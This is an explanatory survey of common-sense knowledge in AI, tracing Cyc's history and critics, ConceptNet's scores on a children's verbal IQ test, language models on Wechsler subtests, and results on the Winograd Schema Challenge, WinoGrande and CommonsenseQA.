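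Counting assertions is a crude way to measure a knowledge base. With 10,000 statements that place animals in their groups, a program would need something like 100 million more, such as "no mouse is a moose", to keep the groups apart. One general rule that two groups are separate unless one is known to contain the other can replace all of those. A good engineer can therefore add a great deal of knowledge while hardly changing the count.

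The cost of each assertion is a better test, because the theory predicted that it would fall sharply as the system learned to help. Liu puts it at about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. This drop may not mean that the take-off had begun. Liu notes that a sevenfold gain over 30 years is ordinary for any industry, and that the later assertions may have been easier, since business rules are usually already written down. Early on, the team estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time spent getting it out of people's heads. In the 2000s an intelligence specialist with a little training could use forms to enter up to 100 facts an hour about terrorist groups, but these were facts such as a group's founding date, which nobody has to work out from scratch.

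Lenat moved the project into a new company, Cycorp, in 1995. Over the following decade, about half of its revenue came from United States government agencies, and most of the rest came from companies that wanted to search several databases with one query. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered Cyc's commercial launch, which came after Lenat had declared the general part of Cyc essentially done. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, doctors looking for subjects for clinical studies could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system would return the patients and the reasoning used to select them.

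The clinic project was Cyc's best argument for a broad knowledge base. Lenat said in 2019 that it had required 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions had been there already. If so, Cyc relied heavily on general knowledge in a specialised job. But this was the company's own count, and Cyc may have used general statements where a cruder shortcut would have given the same answer. Some former employees, whose online comments Liu collected, suspected that much simpler databases would have given clients most of the same results, but nobody published a comparison.

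### What outsiders could establish

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, saw Cyc demonstrated in 1994, when it held about half a million rules. In his written account he asked for more objective measures of progress. His report was still contentious years later, when a contributor to a mailing-list argument, in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, took Pratt to be politely suggesting that Lenat stop making claims he could not back up. The contributor thought it mattered whether Cyc had enough to be useful, not whether it was ahead of other common-sense projects. A visitor can't learn whether Cyc is useful from a demonstration chosen by its builders.

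Project Halo came closer to a proper trial. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could tutor students in science. In a pilot completed in 2003, his company Vulcan had Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German firm Ontoprise each encode 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an American exam for school students who want university credit. Their systems then had to answer new exam questions and justify the answers. All three performed at about the level of the median human candidate, and Cycorp's did no better than the other two.

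That result is creditable for all three teams but awkward for Lenat's theory. Common sense had little chance to help with the answers, because the chemistry questions were inside the field that the teams had encoded, but it should have helped with the encoding. Cycorp began with well over a million assertions about the world, and if a large stock of knowledge makes new knowledge easier to add, its engineers should have covered the 70 pages faster or better than teams without one. Allen's funding for Cycorp's part was about $700,000, or $10,000 a page, which does not suggest that encoding knowledge had become cheap.

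Ohlsson and colleagues met a different problem when they were looking for a system to take a young child's IQ test. They wanted to know what ordinary computer scientists could get out of a large knowledge base without its creators' help, so they wrote sample questions in the style of the test and tried them on Cyc. It answered only a few. They switched to ConceptNet, a simpler store of everyday facts, but noted that Cyc might do better if people trained to use it ran the test. This caveat is fair, since the result may not reflect what Cyc contains. Still, the 1987 definition of the knowledge principle refers to knowledge that a system "can bring to bear", and several capable people could not get Cyc to apply its knowledge to most of the questions.

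In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) admired Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus favour explicit knowledge, which makes them among Cyc's most sympathetic judges, yet they complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. In 2016, Davis suggested that Cycorp choose any task and show Cyc doing it conspicuously well.

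Liu gives the harshest verdict, concluding that Cyc failed and may never reach intellectual maturity. He found no Cyc score on any public benchmark, and his exhaustive search turned up only four English sentences that the company had published with translations into Cyc's logic, including "Bill Clinton sleeps." Liu is openly polemical, and a lack of published results is weaker evidence than a documented failure. But Cyc's makers had 40 years to publish an impressive score, and a strong incentive to do so if they had one.

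### Lenat's last position

Cyc never reached the step of learning by reading, which required it to turn ordinary English into its own logical language. In 2006, a system for doing this got about half its sentences right. In 2023, in Lenat's last paper, he and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning. They thought language models fell short on these and that Cyc had much of what was missing. They proposed combining the two, with language models translating English into Cyc's logic and Cyc checking the models' output. They admitted that the chatbots of the day were often better than Cyc at understanding English. People were still checking every new statement in Cyc by hand.

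The proposal is a sensible way to get some value out of both kinds of system, but it gives up a central part of the original theory. Lenat had always maintained that a program needs a large share of common sense before it can understand language, and that once it had this, understanding would follow. By 2023 Cyc had the hand-coded knowledge but could not read well, and the systems that could read had started without any hand-coded knowledge.

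### Smith's and McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, who had proposed the Advice Taker, was one of two critics who raised deeper problems early on. In June 1987 he wrote to Lenat and Feigenbaum about a draft of their paper. He expected it to be a substantial contribution, but thought that researchers had always accepted the need for domain-specific knowledge, so Lenat and Feigenbaum must want to claim something stronger. He also wondered how much of an existing system would survive the addition of common sense. MYCIN, for example, did not represent events happening in time or the fact that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy was unsure whether someone could simply add this knowledge or would have to rewrite the program from scratch. He guessed that it would need a new foundation but could keep most of its old rules.

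McCarthy's second objection was that knowledge stored in separate frames does not combine by itself. Suppose a system has a frame for horses and another for children's birthday parties, and somebody suggests bringing a horse to the party to give rides. Neither frame contains information about whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others watch while each takes a turn, or what to do about children who are frightened. He thought that only logic, or something equivalent to it, could combine the two frames.

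Cyc's history supports him on both points. The team had to change Cyc's foundations around 1990, when it replaced frames with logic. Lenat would reply that the project was meant to work this way, since he and Feigenbaum had promised to build first and use the failures to find what needed changing. That is a reasonable defence of one rewrite, and the new language seems to have lasted. Logic let Cyc combine facts about horses and parties, but the number of possible combinations then became the problem, which is why Cyc needed its thousand modules.

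In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith criticized Lenat and Feigenbaum for going straight from a broad intuition about knowledge to engineering, without a theory of what makes a stored symbol mean something. He held that meaning depends on circumstances and on what a system does with its symbols. He argued that an encyclopedia relies on its readers to supply the meaning, and that a machine that only stored and rearranged statements would rely on its users in the same way.

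Lenat dealt with part of this in practice. Contexts allowed a statement's truth to vary with time, place and point of view, although the engineers still had to specify each context in advance. He dismissed the idea that a machine needs a body to understand things as "mystical worship". The expert systems offer a better answer to Smith. PUFF's emphysema rule had no meaning for PUFF, but it still led to the right diagnosis because a technician measured a real patient and a physician read the result. Smith's objection is much stronger against the later stages of the plan, in which Cyc was to read and experiment with no one there to interpret. The early plan did lack a theory of how English sentences connect to logical statements, and the project got stuck on that connection.

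### What did Cyc test?

Lenat made several bets at once, and Cyc's record is much worse for some of them than for others.

The bet that Cyc would learn on its own once it had enough knowledge did worst. For years, defenders could say that Cyc was not yet big enough, and the target size rose as the knowledge base grew. That defence failed once Lenat called the system 95 percent ready and then essentially done. Cycorp could still blame its language software, but the plan was for Cyc's knowledge to solve the language problem.

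Writing common sense by hand proved possible but slow and expensive. People wrote 30 million assertions, and clients paid for the results. Lenat and Feigenbaum had also claimed that a system could not reach the point where learning speeds up by learning alone, so people would have to write its initial knowledge by hand. Language models have since acquired very broad knowledge from text without any hand-written initial knowledge, which seriously weakens the case for building a store like Cyc the way Lenat did.

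Cyc's record is weak evidence against the breadth hypothesis, which concerns what a system needs and leaves open how the system gets it. Wolfram agreed with Lenat that an AI must have a great deal of knowledge about the world built in, and thought the open questions were how to encode it and how to use it. Lenat and Feigenbaum promised that fewer than a million frames would bring a significant gain in performance. No such gain is publicly visible. The reason could be that breadth does not help, that Cyc had the wrong knowledge, or that its reasoning could not find the right piece in time, and Cyc's record is not enough to determine which.

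An experiment could have tested whether Cyc helps an expert system handle cases outside its field. A medical expert system would answer a set of such cases, including a few as absurd as the car with measles, once alone and once with Cyc. Specialists would grade the answers blind, as they did for MYCIN. Cycorp had the knowledge base and several medical clients, but if it ever ran such a comparison, it did not publish the scores.

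## A knowledge base takes a child's verbal IQ test

Ohlsson and colleagues wanted to measure common sense in a machine, so they gave a knowledge base called ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, third edition, a test for children between four and about seven. The test's publisher had worked out what is normal at each age by testing about 1,700 children. Following Feigenbaum, Ohlsson and colleagues expected that some of the questions would require a large knowledge base.

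Ohlsson and colleagues chose a young child's test because AI programs of the time were bad at that kind of question. Programs could already do fairly well on multiple-choice word questions from university entrance tests, but in most of the Wechsler test the child has to come up with the answer. One of their examples is "Why is it bad to put a knife in your mouth?", which an average eight-year-old can answer. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers developed their programs on home-made questions, ran the real test under licence, and published only the home-made ones.

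### Triples and a compressed table

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT project that collected everyday statements from volunteers on the web. It stores each statement as a triple, such as (fawn, IsA, deer), in which one of about twenty relations joins two concepts. Other relations include AtLocation, UsedFor and Causes. Each triple also has a strength score and a marker for negation, so ConceptNet can record that penguins cannot fly. This format is much cruder than Cyc's logic, but volunteers can add to it without training.

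Volunteers leave a lot out, and some of what they enter is wrong, so ConceptNet's developers built a compressed version called AnalogySpace. They first dropped statements with little support, which cut the number of English concepts from about 275,000 to 22,000. They then arranged the remaining statements in a table with a row for each concept and a column for each "feature", which is a relation plus a second concept. The row for "steering wheel" might have +1 under "is part of a car", +1 under "is round" and −1 under "is alive". Most cells are empty and count as zero.

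Singular value decomposition then compresses the table A. It rewrites A as a product of three matrices, A = UΣVᵀ. U gives each concept a position along a set of new axes, V gives each feature a position along the same axes, and Σ lists how much each axis contributes. Ohlsson and colleagues kept the 500 axes that contribute most and discarded the rest. They got similar results with 200 to 600 axes.

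With so few axes, the product cannot reproduce every cell exactly, so concepts with similar rows end up with similar values. Suppose volunteers have said that cats and dogs are both furry pets with four legs, but have mentioned tails only for dogs. The cell for cats and tails will probably rise above zero in the compressed table, which is a sensible guess that cats have tails, though no volunteer entered that fact. The loss of detail also removes some noise, according to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017).

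But this kind of compression can lose important distinctions. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020) represented ConceptNet's triples as points in space and found the negated ones almost impossible to tell from the others.

### Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?

To answer a question, the system picks out the concepts it mentions, adds up their rows in the compressed table, and returns the feature with the highest total. Ohlsson and colleagues wrote fewer than 500 lines of code around this. For the sunscreen question, the program worked as follows:

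1. It checked whether the question was about a colour or a number, because those had routines of their own.
2. It saw that the question began with "why", dropped that word, and limited the answer to seven relations that can express a reason, such as Causes, UsedFor and MotivatedByGoal.
3. ConceptNet's language tools turned the rest into four concepts: "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer".
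4. The program removed single words that were already part of a two-word concept, which left "put sunscreen" and "summer".
5. It added up those two rows and took the highest-scoring feature with a permitted relation.

The answer was "UsedFor box". Ohlsson and colleagues called it dreadful.

The failure has at least three possible causes. Step 4 removed "sunscreen", so the program never directly used whatever ConceptNet had on the subject. The useful fact, that sunscreen prevents sunburn, may not have been among the 22,000 concepts. Even with that fact, a good explanation has to connect it to another one, that the sun burns people more in summer, and adding two rows together cannot do that.

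The same procedure did well when a single stored fact was enough to answer the question. It answered that we have refrigerators to store food, that we shower to become clean, and that you can find a penguin at the zoo. Its errors often came from related facts. For example, it answered that the food you swallow goes to the refrigerator. For the question about the knife in the mouth, it gave "UsedFor cut", which Ohlsson and colleagues marked wrong, though it is part of the right answer.

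Small changes in how the program read a question made large differences to its answers. Given only the concept "shake hand", it answered that people who shake hands are thanking someone, flirting or meeting a friend. Given "shake", "hand" and "shake hand" together, its top answer was an epileptic fit. The rule of removing single words fixed that answer but changed the answer to "Where can you find a teacher?" from a school to a band. Asked what a saw is used for, the system answered that an eye is used to see, because the language tools took "saw" for the past tense of "see". It also gave blue as the colour of nearly everything, including snow, until the researchers wrote a special routine for colours.

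### An average four-year-old, on paper

Each of the five verbal subtests gives a scaled score from 1 to 19. The average for a child's age is 10, and about two-thirds of children score between 7 and 13. The table shows ConceptNet's scores by the standards for a child who has just turned four. Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the real test twice, first counting only ConceptNet's top answer to each question and then the best of its top five.

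| Subtest | What the child does | Top answer only | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Says what a word means | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | Says what two things have in common | 13 | 19 |
| Information | Answers a question about everyday facts | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | Names a thing from one to three clues | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Explains things, such as why people shake hands | 7 | 7 |

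An examiner combines three of the subtests, normally Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning, into a verbal IQ with an average of 100. Since a program has no age, Ohlsson and colleagues calculated its IQ as if it were four, five, six or seven years old. Its IQ was 100 at four, 88 at five and 72 at seven, because the same answers earn a lower IQ when compared with those of older children. As a four-year-old, it would be at the 79th percentile with its three best subtests and at the 21st with its three worst. As a seven-year-old, it was below the 10th percentile whichever subtests they used.

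The score of 100 overstates ConceptNet's ability for two reasons. It leaves out Comprehension, the subtest that Ohlsson and colleagues considered closest to a measure of common sense. The test also requires very little of the youngest children. ConceptNet earned only two points on the whole Comprehension subtest, but that is enough for a child who has just turned four to get a 7, which is one standard deviation below average.

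The system also made mistakes that a child would be unlikely to make. In one of the home-made Word Reasoning items, the clues were that the animal has a mane if it is male, that it lives in Africa, and that it is a big yellowish-brown cat. The system's five best answers were, in order, dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might guess a tiger, but would be unlikely to guess a farm. A child who hears that the animal is a cat considers only cats, but nothing in the system's procedure restricted it in this way. Ohlsson and colleagues denied that their result meant ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They offered the IQ test as a way to compare systems and find their weaknesses.

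### What the score says about knowledge

ConceptNet was good at retrieving facts and bad at explaining. It did best on Vocabulary, where the answer is often a single stored fact, and on Similarities, which suited AnalogySpace because it was designed to group concepts by their shared features. The researchers had expected Similarities to be harder, because the program has to look up two things and find where they overlap. Word Reasoning and Comprehension require a person to put several pieces of knowledge together, and the system could do that only by adding them.

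The study cannot establish that the system had enough knowledge and lacked reasoning. The system missed the question about the saw because of language processing. It missed others because it lacked a fact, such as the freezing point of water in Fahrenheit, and some facts were in the full store but not in the compressed one. Ohlsson and colleagues could have separated these causes by writing the queries by hand and then checking, for each wrong answer, whether the necessary triples were there. They didn't, and they wrote that it was hard to say where understanding language ends and common-sense reasoning begins.

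They also did not deliberately vary the size of the knowledge base, but a new release appeared while they were working. The March 2012 version had about 5 percent more concepts than the February 2010 version. Scores on four of the subtests hardly changed. On Similarities, the score for the top answer fell from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations, while the score for the best of five answers rose. The right answer was still in the list, but the system more often ranked something else above it. A 5 percent increase is much too small to show whether more knowledge helps, but this does show that a system can gain knowledge and do worse because it chooses badly among what it has.

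A shortage of entries is not the obvious explanation for ConceptNet's trouble with the word "why". A defender of the breadth hypothesis could point out that 22,000 concepts is far fewer than the million frames Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind, but the comparison here is with small children. At Minsky's guessed rate of four new memories an hour, a four-year-old would have about 140,000. Memories and concepts are different units, but even so, the full ConceptNet had 275,000 concepts.

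### Word questions, dictionaries and text

Other researchers had been giving programs verbal test questions, mostly multiple-choice, for decades. Their work helps answer a question that Ohlsson and colleagues left open, whether the knowledge has to come from a store written by people.

The best-studied set has 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical question asks which of five pairs best matches "mason is to stone", and the answer is "carpenter is to wood". Guessing would score 20 percent, and the average student applying to college scored about 57. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* traces attempts to solve analogies by computer back to Argus, a 1960s program that could solve only the questions its programmer had anticipated. In 2004 Tony Veale's program scored 43 percent by looking for matching paths through WordNet, a dictionary that people had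 organised into a network of related meanings. A program that used statistics from text scored 47 percent, and an improved version called Latent Relational Analysis reached 56.

*Analogy Perception Applied to Seven Tests of Word Comprehension* (Turney, 2011) explains how such a program can work without a dictionary. Its program, PairClass, searched 50 billion words of web pages for short phrases containing both words of a pair, such as "the mason cut the stone with". It replaced the two words with X and Y and counted how often each resulting pattern occurred. "X cut the Y" also occurs with "carpenter" and "wood", so that pair and "mason" and "stone" get similar counts. PairClass scored 52 percent on the SAT questions. It also correctly answered 76 percent of 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, on which the average foreign applicant to an American university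 scored 64.5 percent.

On the same SAT questions, programs that took their knowledge from raw text beat one that used a network written by experts. The programs also differed in method, so this is not a clean comparison of the two sources. Still, the result was evidence, years before language models, against the view that somebody has to write the knowledge down first.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2015) showed in *Solving Verbal Questions in IQ Test by Knowledge-Powered Word Embedding* that hand-written knowledge could still add something. They collected 232 questions from books of IQ tests, covering analogies, synonyms, antonyms and odd-one-out. Their program used the text of Wikipedia to learn a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word, so that words used in similar ways had similar vectors. Standard vectors of this kind scored about 40 percent. Giving each meaning of a word its own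 vector barely raised the score.

The main gain came from adding dictionary relations, such as synonyms and antonyms. Training adjusted the vectors to fit these relations, so if B is an antonym of A, the vector for A plus a vector for "antonym" should land near the vector for B. This raised the score to 51 percent. Two hundred people hired online averaged 46, but the difference is only about 11 questions, and nobody had tested the books' questions on a representative sample of the population. The comparison between programs is more useful. Adding the dictionary relations raised the score by about 11 points, but the program also used them to choose answers in a different way, so some of the gain may come from that method.

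ConceptNet's developers also combined a later release with word vectors learned from text, and *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) reports that the combination worked better than text alone. For a few years it seemed sensible to get most of the knowledge from text and have people supply what text leaves out. Ohlsson and colleagues, too, thought such hybrids might be the next step.

### Language models on adult norms

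Language models skipped that step, and they did very well on the kind of question that had defeated ConceptNet. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scale for adults. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers by the norms for people in their late twenties. Four of the subtests have the same names as those in the children's test, so the pattern of strengths can be set beside ConceptNet's:

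| Subtest | ConceptNet 4 (norms for age four) | Gemini Nano (adult norms) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (adult norms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| Similarities | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Information | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Comprehension | 7 | 12 | 19 |

The columns use different norms, so only the order of the scores within each column is comparable. ConceptNet was weakest on Comprehension and strong on Similarities. Nine of the ten language models scored at least 17 out of 19 on Comprehension, and Similarities was the weakest subtest for nine of the ten. Explaining why people do things was hard for a system that looks up triples, but language models are trained on text that contains many such explanations, so their skill at this may owe as much to stored knowledge as to reasoning.

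Gemini Nano, a small model that Google designed to run on devices such as phones, had the top score for general knowledge and the bottom score for saying how two things are alike. Its overall verbal score was 89, below the human average, while all but one of the other models scored 132 or more. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that a small model may store facts well without being able to do much with them. That fits the 1987 definition, which refers to knowledge a system can bring to bear. One model is weak evidence, though, and its low Vocabulary score suggests that it also lacked some knowledge, or at least could not put it into words.

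Other verbal tests gave similar results. In *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, Klein and Kovacs (2024) gave both chatbots a vocabulary test that adjusts its difficulty to the answers so far. Both scored higher than about 95 percent of previous test-takers, and above the average native speaker with a doctorate. But when the same question came up in more than one session, they gave different answers 42 percent of the time. Once, when asked to pick the two closest words from a list, one of them chose "large" and "big", though "big" was not on the list. People seldom make mistakes like these. Klein and Kovacs warned that the same question may therefore measure different things in people and in machines, which would make a machine's IQ score hard to interpret.

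*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, that took a 14-part IQ test. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the best models scored about 125 on the text questions and that GPT-4 got 79 percent of the verbal questions right. The test had been in print since 1996, so some of its questions and answers may have been in the models' training text. That risk is smaller with the Wechsler tests, whose publisher guards the questions.

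These models date from 2023 and 2024, and human norms are no longer useful for newer ones. The highest possible score on Information is 19, and nearly all models had reached it by 2024. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues therefore wrote harder tests and compared models with one another. Their vocabulary test has 184 multiple-choice questions, weighted towards rare words. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, got 95.7 percent right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, got 99.5 percent. Rare words were no harder for the models than common ones. The IQ figures for the latest models on the site that VentureBeat described in *AI IQ is here* (2026) are converted from other benchmarks, not measured with an IQ test.

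The format of a question also matters, because choosing a definition from five options is easier than writing one, for programs and people alike. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right definition nearly every time, but it scored only at the 9th percentile of adults on the Wechsler vocabulary subtest, where it had to write the definitions itself.

The 2026 study also included 39 reasoning puzzles in plain English that need almost no knowledge of the world. Each describes a few balanced scales with coloured shapes on the trays, and the model has to work out which shapes would balance another scale. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 46 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 percent. Vocabulary scores had almost no room to improve over the same two years. The newer models surely know more than the old ones, but nearly all of the measurable progress on these verbal tests was in reasoning.

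## Commonsense benchmarks with and without a knowledge base

ConceptNet did worst on the questions closest to common sense, and language models later did best on them. The Winograd Schema Challenge shows how that reversal happened, because researchers tried for years to solve it using explicit knowledge, ordinary text, and sometimes both.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought the Turing test rewarded pretence and evasion. His test consists of short reading questions with two possible answers. The best known is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big ..." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

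Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. In that example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence in one sentence and advocate violence in the other.

The organisers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right only half the time. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern also ruled out pairs in which single words give the answer away. In one such pair, women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, and the pronoun can only mean the women. They also rejected an example in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and changed the racecar to a delivery truck because texts often mention racecars and speed together. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning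 that no obvious statistic from a large collection of text would answer them.

They argued that people answer by using their knowledge. To understand the trophy sentence, a reader has to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small, and then work out which of the two is the container. They expected a successful program to need common sense about space, time, emotions, social life and much else. They thought the most likely way to succeed was to write that knowledge down explicitly and give the program procedures for reasoning with it, but they wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

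Winograd schema questions need no specialised knowledge or training, as Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz point out in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The challenge is therefore a better test of the breadth hypothesis than of the knowledge principle as Lenat and Feigenbaum defined it.

### Levesque on how much knowledge a question needs

Levesque and colleagues thought that the trophy question required very little knowledge and the councillors question much more. They placed a third question between the two, which asks what "it" refers to when a large ball crashes through a table because "it" is made of steel, or of styrofoam. The answer is obvious to anyone who knows what styrofoam is.

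Levesque returned to this example in "On Our Best Behaviour", the lecture he gave when he received a research award in 2013. He changed the material's name to XYZZY and supplied four facts about it. XYZZY is a trademarked product, it is usually white, it is 98 percent air, and a Swedish inventor discovered it. Only the third fact helps. It is enough to answer the question, and without it the reader can only guess.

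In his view, a single question may need just one fact, but it has to be the right one. Passing the whole test may still take a large knowledge base, because a program needs the right fact for every question, and nobody knows in advance whether the next one will be about styrofoam, college fees or wolves in a park.

Levesque recommended studying how a simple knowledge base could help a program understand simple language, which would let it build a slightly larger knowledge base, and so on. He did not think somebody should write down a million facts first. Cyc was also supposed to learn by reading, but only after a decade of entry by hand. Levesque saw two large obstacles: people get much of their knowledge through language, and even a child's knowledge involves complicated ideas such as causes and other people's beliefs.

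He also cared about how a program reaches its answer. For example, he asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person thinks of the crocodile's short legs and says no. A program might answer "no" because it finds no text about crocodiles in steeplechases. That answer is correct, but the same method would give the wrong answer for a gazelle.

### How language models beat the test

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016, with six programs and 60 questions about pronouns in ordinary prose. The best program, a neural network, scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that these did no better than chance because their builders had put in only the knowledge that the published examples required.

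In 2018 Ali Emami and colleagues built the first program to beat chance on the standard set of 273 questions. It scored 57.1 percent and had no permanent store of common sense. The program turned each question into search engine queries, extracted sentences from the results and weighed them as evidence for each answer, according to *Ali Emami*, a page from the Quebec research institute Mila.

A 2019 program by Arpit Sharma gives better evidence about where the difficulty lay. It answered 84.2 percent of 285 questions when people translated the sentences into its notation and supplied the background knowledge. When an automatic parser did the translating, the program answered fewer than half. Its reasoning was good enough for most of the test when someone gave it the few facts it needed in the right form. Cyc also got stuck on turning English into logic.

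Language models avoided the translation. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google used one on Winograd schemas by replacing the pronoun with each candidate, which gives "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and choosing the version the model rated more probable. Nobody had to write down any facts about fitting. The scores below, which Kocijan and colleagues collected, are for the 273 questions. People average about 92 percent on nearly the same set. BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and GPT-3 are language models from 2018 to 2020.

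| Year | System | Source of its knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Emami's program | Web searches for each question | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's models | General text | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | General text | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | General text and practice questions on pronouns | 75.1% |
| 2019 | BERT | The same, plus ConceptNet | 75.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | General text and practice questions from WinoGrande | 90.1% |
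| 2020 | GPT-3 | General text | 88.3% |

The two BERT systems come closest in this history to a test with and without a knowledge base. The one with ConceptNet got about one more question right, but on a second set of Winograd questions it scored 83.6 percent against the other system's 89.0. The systems also differed in other ways, but these results show no sign that ConceptNet helped.

WinoGrande, which supplied RoBERTa's practice questions, was meant to be a harder test. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences in the Winograd style. They then filtered out questions that simple classifiers could answer from surface patterns, which left 12,282. People scored 94 percent on the filtered test, and the best model in 2019 scored 79.1 percent. By 2021, a model with extra training on similar tasks had reached about 91 percent.

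As a side effect, the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so more than half of the remaining questions have no twin. Twins were the original protection against word association. Some of the remaining questions are easy to guess, such as whether a man diagnosed with anxiety or a man with bipolar disorder had terrible nerves. Others contain the answer, such as whether round tables or square tablecloths were square.

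In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis, predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for resolving pronouns without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, now agree with him.

### How good the scores are now

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 200 of the original questions, removed five bad ones, and gave the rest to the leading models of January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, getting three of the 195 wrong, and Mistral Small did worst, getting 39 wrong. The best score is above the human average on the original questions, before any were removed, and leaves newer models almost no room to improve.

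The remaining mistakes were mostly the models' own. Faulty questions caused only about a tenth of the errors on this benchmark, but the majority on most of the others that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned. Several strong models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. "It" is the coffee, since a pen full of ink wouldn't make the stirring a bad idea. The models likely chose the pen because pens and ink appear together so often in text.

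Published WinoGrande scores leave a bit more room for improvement. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, cites a 2022 estimate that a language model with Gopher's design would need about two quadrillion parameters to match people on this test. That is roughly 5,000 times the size of the largest open model of 2024. The estimate assumed that only the size would change. Since a model with extra training had already come within three points of people in 2021, the estimate mainly shows that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to improve.

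A high score is less impressive if a model has already seen the questions. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58 percent of the original Winograd questions. They found only 22 of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions in RedPajama, and none in The Pile, another public collection.

They also reworded the validation questions so that the missing word comes at the end of the sentence. The score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell from 78 to 70 percent, and the other models they tested fell by similar amounts. On a sample of 100 of the original Winograd questions, the same model fell from 88 to 66 percent. Having seen the questions in training may explain part of that larger drop, but not the drop on WinoGrande, because models trained on The Pile showed it too.

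Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande scores overstate the models' reasoning, because the models score lower when the questions are reworded. The scoring method could also explain the drop. On the original questions, it compares how probable the same closing words are after each candidate. On the reworded ones, it compares the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which gives common or short words an advantage unrelated to common sense. The study also tested fairly weak models and did not measure how much worse people do on the new wording. Porada supports the concern more broadly, finding that language models do well on standard tests of this kind but often fail after slight changes that would not trouble a person.

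### Giving a model ConceptNet

CommonsenseQA allows a more direct test of explicit knowledge, because researchers have run the same language model on it with and without ConceptNet. Alon Talmor and colleagues released the benchmark in 2018. It has 12,102 questions with five options each. One question is where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water, and the options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain.

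ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links join concepts. To use it on such a question, a program takes each option in turn, finds the concepts in the question and the option, such as "river", "water" and "waterfall", and extracts the part of the graph that connects them. It usually adds a node to represent the whole question. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates each list several times using the neighbours' lists, so information spreads along the links. It then turns the result into a score for the option. The language model produces a second score from the text of the question and the option. The program adds the two scores and picks the option with the highest total.

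Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, tested how much of a graph network the task needs. They retrained three existing networks with a penalty that switched off unnecessary parts, and none lost accuracy. The networks could do without the parts that described what each concept meant, but they needed the parts that encoded the types of links between concepts.

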